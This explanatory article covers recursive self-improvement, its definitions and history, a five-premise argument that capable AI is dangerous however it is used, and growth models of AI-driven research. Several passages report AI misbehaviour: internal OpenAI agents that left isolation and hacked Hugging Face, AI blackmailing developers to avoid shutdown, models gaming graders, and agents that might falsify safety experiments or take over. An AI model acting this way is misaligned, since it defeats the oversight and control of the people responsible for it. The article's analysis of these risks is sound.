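# Recursive self-improvement and the argument that sufficiently capable AI is dangerous however it is used

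## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build or improve AI systems, and each gain makes the next one easier. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1950s, before any machine could attempt it. It became a practical matter when AI companies began using their own models for a large share of the programming and experimentation that goes into new ones.

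Some researchers, campaigners and officials argue from this that once AI can do AI research, high capability is an unacceptable risk by itself, whoever builds the system and whatever people use it for. Capability here means what a system can do when it or its user tries. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, and from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A central fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system.

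### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Each model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by running through a huge body of text and other data and adjusting them step by step until the network predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how the model uses its knowledge. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the patterns of text that led to correct answers.

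Developing AI takes compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. It also depends on software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Researchers find these improvements largely by trial and error. They test an idea on a small model and use the results to decide whether to include it in the next large training run. Engineers write the code, prepare the data and keep the chips working.

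AI now helps with most of these steps, including making training data. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes one method in which a model learns from its own written reasoning when that reasoning reached the right answer, and another in which the model's own judgments serve as the reward. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists the use of AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the broadest account of how the work is currently divided between people and AI. Claude, the company's model, can work out a method for solving a loosely stated engineering problem, and it can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified, but it is much weaker at choosing goals. These uses of AI mostly don't extend to the chip factories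 and power grids that supply the compute.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it.

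Six years afterwards, Good (1965) gave the version that later writers quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

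Good assumed a machine that already surpasses humans at everything, so his argument does not cover one that equals a strong AI researcher but is mediocre elsewhere, which is the case AI companies are now approaching. He also left open how much better each machine would be, and how soon. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the process into stages: AI at human level, AI above the most intelligent human, and AI as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He made an exception for "defeaters" such as disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention. The last stage depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Logic alone does not guarantee this thesis. J. S. Hall observed that if people can eventually build a machine equal to themselves, that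 machine can also build its equal, but it does not follow that either can keep improving without limit.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a mechanism for recursive self-improvement called a seed AI, a program that can access its own code and has enough general intelligence to improve it. He divided any improving process into an improver and the material it works on. Evolution improved the genes of early humans, and human brains have since accumulated culture, but the improvers, evolution and the brain, stayed roughly constant while the material grew. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, better material makes the improver itself more intelligent.

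Yudkowsky expected human programmers to contribute nearly everything at first, and RSI to be "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also foresaw a stage in which the AI would do a significant portion of the work while the programmers' creativity still drove almost all of the progress. Anthropic's description of its own engineering in 2026 is similar, except that Yudkowsky pictured one program working on its own code.

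### From assistance to superintelligence

Discussions of RSI run several ideas together. They come apart as follows.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | People do AI research and use AI as a tool for parts of it |
| Partial automation | AI systems do some of the work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do |
| Full automation | AI systems do all of that work, including the choice of problems and the judging of results |
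| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems build or improve AI systems, and each gain makes the next one easier to produce |
| Intelligence explosion | Progress keeps accelerating because AI improves AI |
| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work |

AI companies disagree about where RSI begins. Some apply the term to any use of AI that feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published in Fortune. Anthropic uses a strict definition, under which a system must design and develop its own successor without human help. Ord deliberately uses a broader one that includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. A laboratory can therefore have been doing RSI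 for years under one definition and not yet have reached it under another. The broader definition seems preferable because feedback and autonomy are separate properties, and a loop can have a lot of one with little of the other.

No term in the table implies the one below it. Assistance can improve without becoming automation, since a programmer who pastes better snippets from a chatbot is still doing the programmer's job. Partial automation can stall if some part of the work is hard to automate. The obvious candidate is research judgment, meaning the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data may not be able to produce great research judgment,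 though it doubts that progress will stall.

Research could also be fully automated without being recursive. Agents could run a laboratory with no people in it and produce better and better speech recognisers without improving themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes such systems from recursive ones because they make their products more efficient, but the efficiency of the research process stays fixed until someone applies that process to itself. Research can also be recursive with people involved throughout, as long as this year's model helps them build next year's.

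Recursion need not lead to an explosion, though Good called that step unquestionable. Each improvement can make the next easier to produce than it would otherwise have been, but the next may still be harder than the last because researchers have already used up the simple ideas. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the situation to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to less than one more, and grows if it leads to more than one. For AI he distinguished a "fizzle", a "combustion" at roughly the pace of ordinary economic growth, and an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the boundary where the extra research productivity from an improvement outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress, which need not happen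 at any particular level of intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique gives some reason to expect such difficulty. It cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, Go and protein folding.

An explosion might not produce superintelligence, because growth could level off first or something other than intelligence could be exploding. Ord points out that recent mathematical models often track the efficiency of AI, so they describe an explosion of labour, in which the same compute runs more and more workers of about the same ability. A million competent researchers are not a superintelligence, though they might discover how to build one. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, after decades of steady work.

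### Four hard cases

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of studies that claim RSI, offers a usable test of the "self" part. What changes must include the system that runs the loop: its weights, memory, harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) or the component that makes the improvements. The definition also requires the change to help produce the next one.

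Automatic tuning of training settings is not recursive self-improvement, because it improves the model but not the program that does the tuning. That program trains many versions of a model with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and keeps the best version. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes this kind of process as ordinary self-improvement, in which performance rises within a fixed algorithm and returns soon diminish. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, put the automatic search for network designs in the same class.

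It is harder to say whether an AI that speeds up the code that trains it is recursively improving itself. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. This exercise is not a loop, because the small system is not Claude. If engineers used the same speedup to train Claude's successor, there would be a loop, but perhaps a short one. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then receives its own code as input. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Faster training code counts as recursive self-improvement only if the compute it frees goes into a model that can find improvements the old one would have missed. On Yampolskiy's account, buying more hardware does not count, because the system runs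 faster without getting better at improving itself.

Definitions of RSI differ most on whether to include a model that writes most of a company's code under human direction. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Ord's definition includes this case, while Anthropic's excludes it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that models have for years helped write the code behind their successors, which he regards as a mild kind of RSI. Yampolskiy had called the work of such mixed teams of humans and AI "indirect" RSI, but doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the human scientists remained unenhanced. The share of code a model writes cannot settle the question, and Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. Evidence that a better model shortens the work on the next one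 would settle it, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that current evaluations measure parts of the self-improvement loop without identifying that effect.

Recursive self-improvement clearly includes cases where the successor shares none of its designer's weights, because the older model's contribution survives in the design, the training code and the data. Ord explicitly includes entirely new systems, and Anthropic's phrase about an AI "designing and developing its own successor" also describes this case. However, the successor must take over the design work. If it only answers customers' questions while the old model continues the research, the process isn't recursive.

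### Whose self?

In that case, the word "self" seems out of place. Yampolskiy noted that if each generation replaces most of the source code, the code cannot be what persists. He suggested reading "RSI" as "recursive source-code improvement". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process refers back to itself, and says "recursive auto-improvement" would be an equally acceptable name.

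Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks that where people draw the boundary of a system matters because it affects what they can expect the system to do. He argues that a fully enclosed loop behaves like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with each pass amplifying the last until only noise is left. A swarm of identically trained copies does not help much, because amplification needs varied input. He adds that recent gains came largely from training on tasks with checkable answers. Strength at those tasks does not show that models are acquiring the other skills that research requires.

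The evidence supports Salvaggio's objection when the loop is sealed. Zhang and colleagues report that most loops of autonomous self-improvement level off quickly, and that language models often reason worse after revising their own work without outside feedback. But a loop can run without people and still not be sealed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes a system that needs little human labour from one whose training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models. A program that learns chess by playing against itself needs no human games, but the rules still determine who won. AI research has some similar checks, such as whether code runs faster or a new model solves more unseen problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that the success of every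 kind of self-improvement depends on how reliable such checks are. Nobody has an equally reliable check for whether a research question was worth asking, so Salvaggio's objection still applies there.

His picture fits less well if the system being improved is a whole laboratory. Some programs do rewrite themselves. *ReSI* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that revises a research agent's code, with each accepted rewrite becoming the agent that the next round edits. At a frontier developer, the process has more steps. The current model writes training code, produces and grades data, and runs small experiments. Staff and agents pick the changes worth keeping. A large cluster of chips trains a new model, evaluators test it, and the company gives it to the same teams that built it. No single program has rewritten itself, but the company has become better at making models. Yudkowsky allowed for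 this in 2013 by writing of "agencies" instead of agents, to include well-coordinated groups. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also include agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure in the loop, and caution that AI assistance alone is not evidence that a loop sustains itself.

People are then part of the loop, and agents can replace them one task at a time. *CARE* adopts a scheme with three settings: a person reviews every update, updates run automatically while people keep oversight and control of release, or nobody intervenes. A company can use different settings for different tasks, so RSI in this sense is unlikely to have a single starting date. At Anthropic, for example, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge, while people still choose most of the research directions.

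## The argument that capability itself is the danger

When AI agents take over a laboratory's research one task at a time, something can go wrong before any customer uses the product, even if nobody means harm. This worry is behind the claim that very capable AI is "harmful in itself". People use that phrase to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

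### Four meanings of "harmful in itself"

| Reading | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic harm | High capability is bad even if nothing bad comes of it | A superintelligence sits on a disk and nobody ever runs it |
| Harm without misuse | High capability can cause a catastrophe although every user means well | A system pursues an aim that nobody gave it |
| Harm during development | The danger arises while a company trains, tests or privately runs the system | A model escapes from a test before its release |
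| Master ability | Skill at AI research gives access to every other dangerous skill | A stolen model builds a better one that can design weapons |

Philosophers call something intrinsically harmful if it is bad apart from anything it leads to. Suffering is the usual example. Almost nobody thinks AI capability is harmful in this sense. People who want to ban superintelligence want to do so because of what they think it would do. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) gives the more common view, which is that reaching RSI is not dangerous by itself but becomes dangerous if people lack control over the systems involved.

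The claim that AI can do harm without being misused is about the cause of the harm, which might happen years after release. A UN scientific panel distinguished two causes in June 2026 when it warned of disasters that AI might bring about "either on its own or due to malicious users" (quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The claim that AI can do harm during development is about timing. Such harm could have either cause, since a misaligned agent or a rogue employee could do damage with a company's internal AI, as Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*.

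The master-ability reading is also compatible with the view that misuse is the danger. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that copies itself out of a company while it is still fairly harmless, then improves itself for months or years until it is extremely dangerous. Thieves could improve a stolen model the same way, without hiring a team of human researchers. Someone who worries only about theft can accept all this and still see no reason to limit what a careful company builds, as long as the company keeps its models secure.

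The claim that AI is dangerous however people use it depends on showing that AI can cause harm without being misused. To justify limits on building AI, proponents also have to show that this harm can happen during development. They single out AI research from a model's other possible skills because they see it as the master ability.

### The argument in five premises

Different writers emphasise different steps, but the argument as a whole goes like this:

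1. AI can do enough AI research to speed up the making of stronger AI.
2. Capability then grows faster than people can understand, test and correct it.
3. Past some level, nobody can reliably control the system, and that includes its developer.
4. An uncontrolled system of that level would do catastrophic harm whatever its makers intend.
5. This can happen before release, so rules on how people use AI come too late.

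Conclusion: people must limit capability, or the process that produces it.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) support most of these steps, though with more hedging. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. Companies use new research systems internally first, so much of this could happen where outsiders can't see it. On premise 4, they write only that loss of control "could potentially" lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, whereas the premise is that catastrophe would follow.

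Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion would erode checks on power, for instance by letting a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. That danger is separate from this argument because it depends on someone keeping control of the system and using it against others.

Premises 1 and 2 are about speed, but speed isn't strictly necessary to the argument. If ordinary research produced an uncontrollable system in thirty years, the danger described in premises 3 and 4 would be the same, though people would have had longer to prepare. Automation can also be dangerous without speed, and Clymer and colleagues treat the two separately. Agents that did most of a laboratory's work could falsify the results of safety experiments or plant unwanted goals in the next model's training data, even if progress were no faster than before.

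The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. Someone who is sure that ordinary research will reach the uncontrollable level anyway can drop premises 1 and 2, which raises the figure to about 51%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they help to show how a person can find every premise likely and still think the whole argument probably fails. Even so, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in any other industry, so a critic has to show that at least one premise is improbable, not just unproven.

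Even if all five are true, the conclusion also requires a policy judgment that some limit would work and that its harms would be smaller than the risk it removed. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warns that one that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Chan and colleagues also point to delayed benefits, such as medical cures, and to the possibility that a government would use its new powers to slow down every company except a favourite.

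### Three test cases

Suppose a program can prove formal statements far better than any mathematician but can do nothing else. If capability were intrinsically harmful, this program would be bad, and that seems a good reason to reject this reading of the argument. A criminal might use its proofs to help break a cipher, but that would be misuse. The program might help people find faster algorithms, but it cannot run experiments, contact anyone or resist a shutdown, so premises 3 and 4 are false of it and premise 1 barely applies.

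"Capability" in the conclusion therefore has to mean a broad set of abilities that includes research, planning and acting through computers, rather than skill at just anything. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. The example depends heavily on the words "nothing else", because a company that makes its theorem prover by training a general language model also has a general language model.

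Suppose a company has an AI system as good as its best researchers and runs it only inside the laboratory. Nobody outside can buy or message the system, so rules on products don't apply to it. Yet it may be working on its own successor, with the company's code, data and chips within reach. It could cause harm during development, and something like this has already happened on a small scale. Chan and colleagues recount how OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Agents from this group coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

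The laboratory case also blurs the line between building and using, because the company uses its own model to build the next one. Premise 5 is clearer if it contrasts release with internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Most people who talk about rules on use are thinking of released products.

The final case is the same AI researcher, with the same weights but no compute for experiments. It can still suggest ideas, but it can't test them at any scale, so premises 1 and 2 hold weakly if at all. Premises 3 and 4 might still hold, because a system that good at programming could perhaps break into other computers and use their compute. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar route for models that copy themselves onto the internet and acquire resources.

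The danger thus depends on both what a system can do and what it has access to, which is why the conclusion has two targets. If speed is the main problem, it might be enough to ration the compute for research while the model continues to answer customers' questions. But rationing comes too late if the model is already beyond control.

### Pathogens and fissile material

The principle behind this conclusion has precedents. Governments already restrict dangerous pathogens and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), regardless of what the owner wants them for.

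A virus can escape from a laboratory whose staff only wanted to make a vaccine, and the riskiest step may be the experiment that makes the virus more infectious. Governments therefore regulate experiments and buildings as well as weapons. Viruses thus illustrate both harm without misuse and harm during development. But AI systems, unlike viruses, can become aware of a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, as the safety researcher Paul Christiano said in lectures reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A laboratory can also keep a virus in a freezer for decades, whereas a company gains nothing from an AI researcher that it never runs. And people know from experience that viruses kill, while premise 4 is a forecast.

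Inspectors track fissile material by weight, even in countries that only run power stations, because a large enough stock puts a bomb within reach. An AI ability that puts other dangerous abilities within reach is similar. The analogy fits poorly with the claim that AI could cause harm without being misused, because stored plutonium doesn't assemble itself into a weapon. Accidental chain reactions do happen, but they endanger people nearby, not the whole world.

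Nobody can calculate the level of capability at which control of an AI fails, the way physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb takes. AI models are also easier to reproduce. Every kilogram of plutonium takes heavy industry to produce, but anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. In this respect the chips that run AI are more like fissile material than the models are, because chips are physical objects that are hard to make and can be counted.

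### Who holds which version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the strongest version of the argument, which doesn't need premises 1 and 2. In their 2022 essay *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger say the main lesson of the previous decade was that people might fumble their way to a very powerful general AI before it has done much to improve itself. If its workings were complicated and messy enough, such a system might master nanotechnology and use it to kill everyone before it could work out how to redesign itself. Self-improvement still matters on this view because it would take AI rapidly past human ability and would probably make the system harder to understand and to align with what people want.

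Soares and Bensinger explain why MIRI spent so many years on self-improvement if it isn't essential to the argument. They say that around 2008 most people either ignored the subject or doubted that AI could far surpass humans. MIRI discussed self-improvement in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its old pace even after AI had joined in the research. Hanson thought that power lay in human culture as a whole, which he believed no superintelligence could outstrip.

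A commenter on the essay disputes this history, noting that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself. The essay also treats AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human players at Go and chess by playing against itself, as a vindication. AlphaZero supports the modest claim that machines can surpass human experts without learning from them. But it is no evidence for premise 4, because a board game has fixed rules and there is nothing outside the game for the program to take over.

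In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that makes no exception for careful builders or good purposes. In a retrospective with the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before any of the agents hacked another company. They think banning recursive self-improvement alone would be inadequate, because one large training run designed entirely by people might be enough to produce a dangerous AI.

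The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, focuses on the process instead. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), called for immediate limits on the use of RSI, to last only until researchers have made it safe. This demand depends on Premise 1, because without that premise there would be no dangerous process to limit.

Brakel attributes the same demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In an open letter of 14 September 2026, Türk made other, broader requests, asking governments to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do and to require companies to check their effects on human rights, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). A week earlier, Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that AI that escapes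 its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid a shutdown, "is AI that is too powerful", according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026).

That remark blames the system's power, but escape and blackmail are evidence of unwanted aims at least as much as of ability. A weak model might attempt blackmail and fail, and a much stronger one might never try. Türk has to show harm without misuse, and the examples involve both capability and misalignment.

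Anthropic treats premise 3 as a possibility. In one future it describes, the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In another, the models are aligned and capable enough to discover new safety methods, or wise enough to stop if they can't. The company counts this among the things it is least certain about. It still expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, so it accepts a serious possibility as enough to support the conclusion under those conditions.

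Christiano had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, giving the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he put the danger within three years. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

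In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Field (2026) reports a worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In this account, harm can occur without anyone misusing the models or wanting a bad outcome. The mechanism does not require an intelligence explosion, although a forecast of three years does assume fast progress.

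Christiano also expects that a takeover would be hard to recognise. Gibbs quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and sow confusion, so that people in the street could not tell whether AI had caused the trouble or a government or company was abusing it. In a crisis, people might therefore be unable to distinguish misuse from harm without misuse until afterwards.

Google DeepMind instead classified the same risk as misuse. Its 2025 safety framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, refers to "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", with the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models as the possible result. This is the master-ability reading, but with a person misusing the model as the source of the danger. A company that fears misuse will protect the weights from theft and restrict who may use the model. Those measures are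 worth having, but they do little about a misaligned model that the company has already authorized for internal use. "Unsafe attainment" could perhaps cover a well-meaning developer who moves too fast, although "misuse" is an odd word for that.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Campaigners and company leaders might not be typical of the people who do the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the participants worked at frontier developers and four had left them. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

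The interviewers found seven people by searching the literature on topics such as RSI, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. With this recruitment method and a 14% response rate, the counts can't show what AI researchers in general believe, as the interviewers acknowledge. The counts are more useful for showing which worries go together.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. One researcher at a frontier developer called it "like a superset worry relative to all the other ones". This is the master-ability reading, which covers misuse as much as loss of control. The fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it appears in 17 transcripts and is close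 to premise 2. Concentration of power comes up in six. The interviewers never put the whole argument to anyone, so these figures show support only for parts of it.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons such as limits on compute. Twenty placed automated research among the worst risks, so at least 11 must have done so despite having these doubts, and their worry can't rest on an intelligence explosion alone.

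The clearest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, and most of those with little concern about the risk were academics. Lab researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement at work. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one doctoral student said that raising such topics could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

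Each side can explain the other's views. People inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail one after another, but believers in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs there, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Later evidence favours the companies' researchers on premise 1. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, though this doesn't settle whether growth would be explosive.

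Premise 5 depends partly on whether companies would keep such systems to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected they would and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy cited competitive advantage and the shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue.

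Participants agreed about the danger but disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments when someone crosses them. Almost all of them favoured making the companies' work more transparent. One researcher at a frontier developer thought AI might come to automate AI research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban adopted in advance would only have held back useful progress.

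## Whether AI research by AI would feed on itself

The first premise of the argument is that AI can do enough AI research to speed up the development of stronger AI. This raises an empirical question, how much faster companies already work because of AI, and a theoretical one, whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research.

Most theoretical work on this question starts from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers produce ideas and ideas get harder to find. In 2025 and 2026 several groups adapted the model to AI. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about compute and how much of the research AI can do.

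### A workforce that grows with its own output

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given quantity of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let E stand for research effort, meaning the amount of research work done each month. The model is then a single equation:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

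The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a constant number of researchers makes smaller percentage gains as A rises. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

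Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. Holding compute fixed is reasonable over a short period, because a company can start using a better model for research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Research effort E then equals compute times efficiency A, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

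Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the two pass 1 at the same point.)

The threshold is easiest to see when there is no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, because ideas have become harder to find. But the workforce has also doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, and twice as many workers finish it in 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much work, and twice as many workers need 1.35 times as long.

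The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for eight doublings (a 256-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 19 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 14 years |

A penalty for parallel work makes both outcomes milder but doesn't change which one occurs. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is still 2 but λ is 0.5, this factor is 0.84, so progress still accelerates, but much more slowly.

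### Why the curve stops short of infinity

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months, so the curve, taken literally, reaches infinite software efficiency by then. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers use such a curve because it may fit well for a while, just as exponential growth describes a bacterial colony until the food runs out.

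The equation breaks down because it treats feedback as instantaneous. In the example, the tenth doubling would take about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Training a frontier model currently takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and more efficient training would shorten the run itself, but a large experiment will always take some time.

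Ord's main contribution is to work out how much the outcome depends on the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite, however large the gain per round. But if the rounds shorten quickly enough, capability becomes infinite in a finite time even if each round adds the same modest amount. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind. If digital researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, the faster researchers could do it again in one year, then in six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

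Ord thinks the time between AI generations will probably reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortened each generation, then continue at a steady exponential rate once the work ran at machine speed, and finally level off near the limits of current chips, neural networks or training data. Growth could be faster than exponential for part of that time without capability ever becoming infinite. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but even if the pattern continued for ever, capability would be finite at every date.

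Whether a curve would run to infinity depends on its whole future course, so a measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration today but only weak evidence of how far the acceleration will go.

### Estimates of r from past progress

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency in some field by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in an influential 2025 report on what they called a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better software without more chips. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether the returns would be high enough for progress to accelerate.

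*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Rates of progress in AI software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
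| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above it. Few people work on this question, and some of them wrote more than one of these papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than six independent studies would be. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

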